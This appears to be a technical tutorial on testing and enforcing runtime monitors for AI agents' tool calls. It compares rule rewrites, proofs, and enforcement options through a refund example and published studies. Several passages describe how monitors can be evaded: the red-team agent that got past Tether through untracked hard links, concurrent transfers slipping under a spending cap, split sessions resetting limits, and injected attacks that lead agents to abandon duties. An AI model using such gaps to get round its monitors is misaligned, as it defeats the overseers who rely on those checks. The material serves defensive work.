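A recorder crash can look like an agent crash, because the log stops in both cases. The recorder should therefore write its time events from a process that does not depend on the agent, so that readers can distinguish the two. If the time events continue while the agent's events stop, the agent is silent. If both stop, the recorder may have failed, and the gap should not be taken as evidence that the agent did nothing.

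## Testing that the rewritten rules are right and their verdicts final

A rewritten rule may still withdraw violations, or it may keep violations that are wrong. For example, the permanent-storage version of rule C never withdraws an alert, but it flags every refund. No single check catches both faults, so the shop needs several, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

### Replay every prefix

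Prefix replay needs only an engine and some recorded runs. A script evaluates the rules after each event of a run and compares each set of violations with the previous one. If uᵢ is the prefix with i events, the *retraction count* of a run with n events is

R = |Viol(u₀) \ Viol(u₁)| + |Viol(u₁) \ Viol(u₂)| + … + |Viol(uₙ₋₁) \ Viol(uₙ)|,

where X \ Y contains the members of X that are not in Y. On the refund run, R is 1 for rule A, 0 for rule B and 1 for rule C.

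The script should also measure the *settling delay*, which is the number of events from a refund to the first prefix on which its verdict is final. For the refund at position 3, the delay is 2 under rule A, 0 under rule B and 1 under rule C. The delay shows how much waiting each rewritten version of rule C requires.

The script should measure this delay by recording when the `pending` fact for the refund disappears, because the alerts alone don't show it. The session-end rule produces no alert at any point in the refund run, although its "no violation" verdict was provisional until the confirmation arrived.

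If a rule is meant to prevent harm, the script should also check whether its first alert comes before the harmful call. On the STAC attacks, Kekatos and colleagues found that at least one rule fired before the final harmful call in 57 of 483 cases. In 297 cases the first alert came only at that call, and in 129 no rule fired.

A positive retraction count proves that a rule is not monotone in the trace, if the recorder only added facts. A count of zero does not prove that the rule is monotone. Rule A, for example, could never withdraw an alert on the AgentDojo runs, because they contain no approvals. The script should therefore also report how many runs contain a refund followed by an approval, and how many contain a refund followed by a confirmation.

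### Try every short trace

The shop can fill the gaps in its recordings by generating traces. With four possible events, say a refund, an approval, a confirmation and a lookup, all for order 17, there are 4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 traces of length zero to six. The script adds a session-end event to each trace, compares the refunds that the old and new rules flag once the session has ended, and looks for violations that are reported partway through a trace and later disappear.

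| New rule | Old rule | Traces where the final results differ | Traces where the new rule retracts a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1,701 | 0 |
| C, at the session end | C | 0 | 0 |
| C, three-event deadline | C | 297 | 0 |
| C, deadline without `event(D)` | C | 297 | 2,275 |
| C, stored permanently | C | 2,363 | 0 |

The last two rows show why the script needs both checks. Without `event(D)`, the deadline rule flags the right refunds in the end but raises false alarms before the deadline. The stored version has no retractions, so only comparing the final results reveals its error.

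An author can test the script by verifying some of these counts by hand. Rules A and B differ exactly when the trace contains an approval and the first refund comes before the first approval. Of the 5,461 traces, 3,402 contain both a refund and an approval. Swapping the two event types pairs each trace that has the refund first with one that has the approval first, so the rules must differ on half of those 3,402 traces, or 1,701.

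A difference is not necessarily an error. This is one of the shortest traces on which the three-event deadline and the original rule C disagree:

| Position | Event | Rule C | Three-event deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | violation | none |
| 2 | Lookup | violation | none |
| 3 | Lookup | violation | none |
| 4 | Lookup | violation | violation |
| 5 | Confirmation | none | violation |
| 6 | Session end | none | violation |

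The customer received a confirmation, but one event after the deadline. Testing can't settle whether that should count as a violation, because the two rules express different requirements. The owner of the refund policy has to accept or reject the new meaning, which is easier to judge from a five-event example than from two Datalog programs. For rules A and B, the shortest example has two events, a refund and then an approval.

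The traces must be long enough for the rules to differ. The deadline rule and rule C agree on every trace up to length four. A ten-event deadline would need traces of length 12, and there are about 22 million traces up to that length, so it's easier to test the rule with a deadline of three and then change the number to ten.

The test traces also need to include at least two orders. If an author forgets to match the order number in a helper, an approval of order 18 will cover a refund on order 17, and no trace about a single order can reveal this. Two orders with three event types each, plus a lookup, give 137,257 traces of up to six events, which is still manageable.

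### Damage the record on purpose

The generated traces are complete and in order, unlike many real logs. Perturbation tests change the record and check whether the resulting verdict is correct.

| Change | Correct response | Failure exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver an approval's record after the refund that it preceded | unknown until the watermark, then no violation | the rule treats a late record as a missing event |
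| Swap the log positions of two concurrent events | same verdict, if the rule concerns what the agent knew | the verdict depends on logging order |
| Drop the session-end event | an unconfirmed refund stays pending | the system treats silence as success, or nothing closes a dead session |
| Insert an unrelated event | same verdict, unless the rule counts events | the recorder mistakes one kind of event for another |
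| Split the run into two sessions | a limit per customer still applies | the agent can reset the limit by starting again |

Rule B fails the late-delivery test unless it waits for a watermark. For the reordering test, the script must not swap causally linked events, since that would create a run that could not have happened.

Timing can also defeat a rule that contains no `not`. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in Dogwood, an AWS policy language for setting conditions on an agent's earlier tool calls. A policy caps total transfers at 5,000 dollars by adding up the amounts in the responses to completed transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once, no response has arrived yet, so the policy allows all three. If the policy adds up requests instead, it denies the third. Neither a retraction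 count nor a replay of runs in which each transfer finishes before the next begins would reveal the problem.

The same delay can cause needless denials. AWS's agent policy service records a response only when the action completes. *Temporal policies*, in the service's documentation, includes a policy that permits a sale of shares only after the response to a matching approval. An agent that requests the approval and the sale at the same time may have the sale blocked, so AWS advises developers to wait for the approval's response first. According to the same documentation, a limit on the number of calls applies within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The split-session test checks whether a caller could avoid the limit by spreading its calls across sessions.

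Inserting unrelated events would have caught the keyword error in Kekatos and colleagues' first version. That version counted 595 calls to invite or remove Slack users as approvals, and each one kept the rules from firing for the rest of its run. Correcting the error raised detection of successful Slack attacks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

Kekatos and colleagues also ran perturbation tests on MonPoly, using generated traces. They moved events across the edge of a time window, changed identifiers, reordered and duplicated events, and inserted irrelevant ones. MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. They point out that they wrote the traces for the same policies MonPoly was checking, so the result shows that the operators work as specified, not that the policies catch attacks.

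### Prove it for every trace

A proof can cover traces of any length. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the policy that its monitor, also called Tether, enforces on coding agents. The monitor runs each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system, infers from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. The policies are rules about the current security state rather than Datalog programs, and they are written in a language embedded in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

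The security state consists of the agent's privilege level, a label for the most sensitive data that it has read, and labels for files and network addresses. To verify a policy Π, its author specifies a starting state S₀ and a description of bad states. The claim is that no sequence of actions under the policy leads to a bad state:

for every finite trace a, the state exec(Π, S₀, a) is not bad.

The proof is by induction on the trace. It has to show that the starting state is not bad, and that a permitted action never leads from an acceptable state to a bad one. An example is the claim that an agent which starts without secret data never reads any. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Only two of the 11 kinds of action, reading a file and receiving network data, change the agent's label, which becomes the higher of its old value and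 the source's label. The policy permits these two actions only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. If the agent's old label was also at most Sensitive, so is the new one, and the claim therefore holds after any number of steps.

Sometimes the induction needs a stronger claim. For example, proving that a secret file's contents can't reach the agent through a copy also requires proving that every copy carries the label Secret.

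The same method works for a monitor that lets a refund through only if the order already has an approval. The claim that every refund in the trace has an earlier approval holds for the empty trace, which has no refunds. Adding an event doesn't change earlier refunds or approvals, and if the new event is a refund, the monitor has already found its approval. With a gate on closing the session, the shop can prove in the same way that no session closes normally while a confirmation is pending. It can't prove that the agent will eventually send the confirmation, because Tether's method, like any proof about bad states, covers only safety requirements.

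Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. They use a language model to write the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects invalid proofs. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a counterexample, a trace that leads to a bad state. If it finds neither, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

The theorem covers only actions that the monitor receives, so it assumes that Tether infers them correctly from system calls. If Tether misses an action, data can escape even though the theorem is still true. The theorem also relies on the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and Lean itself. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference by generating file operations with known effects and carrying them out through randomly chosen system mechanisms. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell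 from 40% to 0% over three versions, as the team fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which give a file a second name.

The theorem also does not show that the policy is usable, since a policy that denies everything would satisfy all seven properties. Sistla and colleagues therefore replayed recorded runs as well. In these replays, Tether stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs.

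Not every policy language supports such proofs. According to InfoQ, Dogwood extends AWS's Cedar language with conditions on past events, but Cedar's automated analysis tools do not work with those conditions. People who write rules with them have to rely more on the other checks.

### Compare independent engines

Even a correct rule can give wrong verdicts if the engine has a bug. One way to find such bugs is to run two implementations on the same input. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, reports that Cedar's developers compare its production code with a Lean model on about 100 million random tests every night. Another approach is to prove the engine correct. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for multi-agent systems with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and notes that most deployed monitors have no such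 proof.

Kekatos and colleagues' four monitors flagged the same 347 attacks. This is good evidence against an engine bug, since one monitor uses a different algorithm and another has a verified core. But all four received the same log and the same requirement, so if either was wrong, all four results would have been wrong. Similarly, every correct engine running rule A will report no violation in the completed refund run, even if the shop required approval before payment.

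The translation from tool names to event types affected the results much more than the choice of engine did. Across four versions of that translation, the share of successful AgentDojo attacks detected ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

To test the requirement, the shop needs two people who work independently, each writing a rule from the policy's original wording, and can then compare the two rules' results on all short traces. If one writes rule A and the other rule B, the comparison will produce the two-event trace that the policy's owner has to judge. Agreement is weaker evidence here, because both people may have misread the policy in the same way.

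### When a rule set is ready

Before a rule set can block anything, it should run on live traffic without enforcement, for which AWS provides a log-only mode. This shows how often the rules would have blocked a call, but not how the agents would have responded. A reviewer can then approve the rule set if:

1. The policy's owner has seen the shortest trace on which each old and new rule differ, and has accepted the new meaning in writing.
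2. Every rule that claims final violations has a retraction count of zero, both on recorded runs that include late approvals and confirmations and on all short traces with two orders.
3. Late or missing records produce "pending" or "unknown", and never a final verdict that later changes.
4. Each rule that can trigger an irreversible action has passed the polarity test or has a proof, with its assumptions about the record written down.
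5. Someone is responsible for keeping those assumptions true. For Dogwood, InfoQ lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names and durable storage among the requirements.
6. The rules can't change during a session, because a new rule can withdraw an old rule's violations. AWS enforces this by invalidating open sessions when someone adds or updates a policy that depends on past events.

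## What to do while a verdict is still open

At position 3 of the refund run, the agent has paid the customer but has not sent a confirmation, so the requirement behind rule C is currently violated. If the shop accepts approval after payment, the requirement behind rule A is currently violated too. Later events may settle both, but the monitor has to decide now how to treat the agent's next call. The right response depends partly on who can still meet each requirement. The agent can send the confirmation itself, but only a supervisor can give the approval.

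### Five responses and their costs

The monitor can let a call through, remind the agent, hold the call until someone meets the obligation, block it, or ask a person. For the missing confirmation, it does this on whatever call the agent makes after the refund. For the missing approval, it can act earlier, on the attempted refund, even if the policy lets the shop pay first.

| Response | Cost if the confirmation is missing | Cost if the approval is missing |
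|---|---|---|
| Let the call through | if the agent forgets, the shop finds out when the session ends | if the supervisor refuses at position 5, the shop has already paid 50 dollars |
| Remind the agent | one extra message, which the agent may ignore | the agent can't approve anything, so at best it asks the supervisor |
| Hold the call | other work waits for the confirmation | the customer waits for the money until position 5 |
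| Block the call | the agent has to repeat the call after confirming | the agent has to repeat the refund after the approval, and may not |
| Ask a person | a reviewer spends time on something that the agent was about to do | the supervisor has to answer sooner |

A held call stays in a queue until the monitor releases it, while a blocked call returns an error and the agent has to try again. Holding therefore suits agents that don't retry, such as the one that Xiao and colleagues observed in their healthcare tasks. But the customer may have cancelled the request by the time the approval arrives, so the monitor should check the policy again before it releases the call. The hold also needs a time limit, after which the monitor denies the call.

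The monitor must not hold or block a call that could meet the obligation. If it treats rule C's alert at position 3 as final and blocks everything afterwards, it also blocks the confirmation at position 4 and causes the violation it reported. Similarly, an agent waiting for approval must still be able to ask for it.

Asking a person about every open verdict is impractical. Every refund briefly violates rule C's requirement, so a shop with 10,000 refunds a day would send its staff 10,000 questions a day, most of which would no longer matter after the agent's next event.

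### Choosing a response

As a rough rule, holding the call is better than letting it through when pL > w. Here p is the probability that nobody ever meets the obligation, L is the loss if nobody does and the call has already gone through, and w is the loss from waiting. The average loss is pL if the call goes through and w if it is held, assuming the hold prevents all of L.

Suppose supervisors never approve 2% of refunds and the shop can't recover the 50 dollars. Then the expected loss, pL, is 1 dollar per refund, so the shop should hold each refund if the delay costs less than that. If the shop can cancel a refund within a day, L is close to zero, so it can pay at once. A reminder lowers p only if it reaches someone who can act. For rare and very large losses, such as the deletion of a customer database, the monitor should wait even if the delay costs more than pL, because an average is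 a poor guide to such losses.

| Next call | The agent can meet the obligation | Only someone else can |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | let it through and remind the agent | let it through and remind that person |
| Irreversible | hold or block it until the agent has acted | hold it and ask that person |

The lower row applies when the call would make the loss permanent or the obligation impossible to meet. Closing the session moves no money, but it belongs in this row while a confirmation is pending, because the agent can't send the confirmation afterwards. An unrelated email to another customer can go ahead, even though the agent can't unsend it.

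If nobody can meet the obligation any more, the violation is final. Waiting won't change the verdict, so the monitor should block calls that would make the damage worse.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

A monitor that can only halt runs can enforce only safety requirements. This limit comes from Schneider's work in 2000, on which Xiao and colleagues build. To enforce a requirement, such a monitor must halt every run that would violate it and no run that would satisfy it. Like a rule that reports only final violations, the monitor can act without error only on a bad prefix. A requirement is therefore enforceable this way only if every violating run has a bad prefix, which makes it a safety requirement.

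Halting a run does harm when the rule requires a follow-up, because it turns "currently violated" into a final violation. If the monitor halts the refund run at position 3, the customer has the money but never gets the confirmation.

Monitors with more powers can enforce more. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes edit automata, a model associated with Ligatti, Bauer and Walker. An edit automaton can suppress an event or insert one on the system's behalf. It could enforce rule C's requirement in two ways:

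- It inserts the confirmation itself when the agent tries to close the session without one.
- It withholds the refund until the agent attempts the confirmation, then releases both in order.

The second method generalises to other requirements. The monitor withholds events while the requirement is currently violated and releases them as soon as the whole trace would satisfy it. For runs that end, this enforces any requirement that an empty run satisfies. It can fail for runs that never end. For example, if the agent always issues a new refund before it confirms the last one, some refund is always unconfirmed, so the monitor never releases anything, even though the agent eventually confirms each refund.

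Cassar gives two standards for judging an enforcer. It is *sound* if the resulting behaviour always meets the requirement, and *transparent* if it leaves a correct run unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. A monitor that blocks all refunds is sound for rule C's requirement but not transparent.

Withholding a refund is harder with a real agent than with an abstract sequence of events, because the agent usually waits for the payment service's answer before it continues, and it shouldn't tell the customer about a refund that may still fail. Inserting a confirmation is easier, because the order number and the amount are already in the record. But a monitor must never insert an approval, because a forged approval would satisfy the rule even though no supervisor had made a decision.

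Suppression also has to happen before the tool runs. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues note that this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

### Reminders and required next calls

ContrAgent blocks a call only if the violation would be final. Each contract specifies whether the monitor then simply blocks the call, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or escalates to a person. The agent receives a message that names the contract, explains the problem and, where possible, gives the required next step, such as checking the policy first.

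ContrAgent also reminds the agent of follow-ups. If a contract requires a particular call as the agent's next action, ContrAgent prompts for that call as soon as the trigger occurs. If the contract sets no deadline, ContrAgent lists the pending obligations at the end of the session and prompts the agent to meet them.

In the refund run, an open-ended contract would produce no reminder, because the agent confirms the refund at position 4 without one. This avoids needless interruptions, but in a long session the reminder may come days after the payment, and an agent that has crashed will not act on it. Because a reminder isn't a verdict, a shop could send one earlier, after a fixed number of events, without changing the requirement.

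Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks the system blocked.

| Method | Mean success | Mean safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | |
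| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker agent model, safety fell to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent, although ContrAgent's success rate dropped to 68%. Blocking final violations therefore had little downside on these tasks, and the protection didn't depend on how well the agent followed instructions.

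These figures do not separately measure how well the system handles pending obligations. The safety score measures whether the system blocked forbidden actions, but a pending obligation is an action the agent still has to take. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, checks on values and thresholds accounted for 74% to 100% of the violations caught, depending on the model. Whether the end-of-session reminders work has not been tested.

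A more forceful reminder gives the agent the exact calls it still has to make. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes such a system for in-car assistants. One of its policies requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the system estimates the car's state after that action and finds, say, two windows still open too far. It returns the proposal with the two missing calls written out, and nothing runs until the assistant has revised the proposal or used up its revisions.

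For the refund run, this would mean returning a draft that contains a refund but no confirmation. Both calls would then go out together, which is nearly the same as withholding the refund until the agent attempts the confirmation. The shop would still have to ensure that the confirmation goes out only if the payment succeeds.

On 30 hidden benchmark tasks with three attempts each, the share of tasks that succeeded every time rose from 50.0% to 53.3%, or one more task. The share that succeeded at least once rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. Bouchekir and colleagues ran the check for owed calls alongside 25 other checks and a second model, so the results don't show how much that check contributed.

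### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez compared a mild form of enforcement with a harsh one. Their *block-and-warn* setting blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* also blocks calls, but it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. They ran seven models 360 times each in each setting and without enforcement. The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies, and accuracy is the share of runs with the correct final answer. Averaging their results over the models gives:

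| Setting | Mean compliance | Models with better compliance | Mean accuracy | Models with better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.764 | | 65% | |
| Block-and-warn | 0.855 | 5 of 7 | 67% | 2 of 7 |
| Soft-block | 0.747 | 4 of 7 | 52% | 0 of 7 |

Elkoussy and Perez call soft-block the worst setting for four of the seven models. Their tables show the lowest compliance under soft-block for three models and the lowest accuracy for five. They attribute the harm to forced termination, which prevents the agent from recovering. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because when a run ends early, the agent can't make the remaining required calls, and every open requirement counts as violated.

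This is a good reason not to end runs automatically, but it is weaker evidence about acting on open verdicts. The live check may have treated open constraints as violated, in which case the experiment measured the harm of acting too early. But if the check applied stricter constraints than the printed ones, the experiment measured only the harm of blocking and stopping in general.

Block-and-warn lowered accuracy for five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell from 94% to 71%. Average accuracy rose only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B (51% to 91%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (56% to 79%). A team should therefore test enforcement with the model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

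The tools in this experiment only did arithmetic, so stopping a run did no harm outside it. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a real transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. A monitor that ends runs in the shop should first check for payments without a confirmation and pass them to someone who can finish the work.

### Allowing only permitted sequences

Another approach is to specify in advance which sequences of calls are acceptable. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It doesn't see emails, web pages or other data that an attacker could control, unless the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from such a source. A policy for the refund could read:

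```
lookup_order . issue_refund . send_confirmation
```

The dots mean "followed by". Sapien permits a call only if the trace, with that call added, is still a prefix of a permitted sequence. After the refund, the agent can therefore only send the confirmation. Sapien denies any other call, and the denial is final for that attempt.

But the agent can still stop after the refund, because a trace that ends there is also a prefix of the permitted sequence. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien prevents unauthorised calls but does not guarantee that the agent finishes the task. An attacker who persuades the agent to give up triggers no denial, so an open follow-up still needs a check when the session ends.

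Sapien can also permit a step and then block its required follow-up. Its policies can place conditions on data, for example that the confirmation must go to an address found in the order. The engine checks the conditions on the proposed call, but not whether the agent can satisfy later ones. If the order contains no address, Sapien permits the refund and then denies every confirmation. The policy should therefore check that the follow-up is possible before it permits the irreversible step.

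When Sapien denies a call, it gives the agent the reason and doesn't ask the user, because Tiffany and colleagues don't want to shift enforcement onto people. They leave confirming irreversible actions to a separate policy, since the request alone doesn't show how much risk the user accepts.

In tests with four models, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. Some of the failures came from wrong guesses about data, such as a policy that used "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Tiffany and colleagues also asked whether an attacker in full control of the agent could reach a goal without breaking the policy. Sapien ruled this out in 93% to 95% of 949 AgentDojo cases, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, Sapien ruled it out in 65% of cases for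 one model, compared with 32% for the list. This protection does not cover attacks in which the agent only leaves a duty undone.

### Checking the plan before the run starts

If an agent writes its whole plan in advance, a checker can settle some follow-up requirements before the first call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for CaMeL, a defence against injected instructions in which a language model writes the plan as a short, restricted Python program. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state model, with a state for each step and a branch for each "if". A model checker then examines all paths through the model to test requirements written in temporal logic.

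One requirement is that an agent that opens a security ticket must eventually resolve or escalate it. On a live trace, the verdict stays open until the agent does one or the other. The plan already shows the later steps, so the checker can find a path on which the agent opens a ticket but never resolves or escalates it. The checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the language model revises the plan. Before any money moved, the checker could find a branch in the shop's plan that issues a refund and skips the confirmation.

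Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan for a security analyst's agent and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different requirement. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data caught one. In four more tests with plans written by a language model, CaMeLoT caught every bad plan. These tests show that the method can express follow-ups, but they are too few, and too closely matched to the requirements, to show how often it would help in practice.

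Loops can cause the method to block safe plans, as Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge, because CaMeLoT's model allows a loop either to continue or to exit after each pass, whatever the real program would do. Suppose a plan refunds three items in a loop and then sends one confirmation. The model includes a path that never leaves the loop, so the checker may report that the confirmation is never sent, unless someone has specified that loops end.

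The plan also lacks information that arrives during the run. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies on tools with side effects, and left those that depend on run-time data to CaMeL's live checks. CaMeLoT's rule about human approval has a similar gap. It requires the plan to request approval before isolating a computer from the network, but the request alone satisfies the formula. The agent could therefore isolate the computer without approval unless the request tool waits for a positive answer.

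Many agents choose each call only after reading the previous result, so they have no complete plan to check. Even with a complete plan, the email service may fail or the agent may crash after the refund, so the shop still needs the session-end rule to find customers who never received their confirmation.
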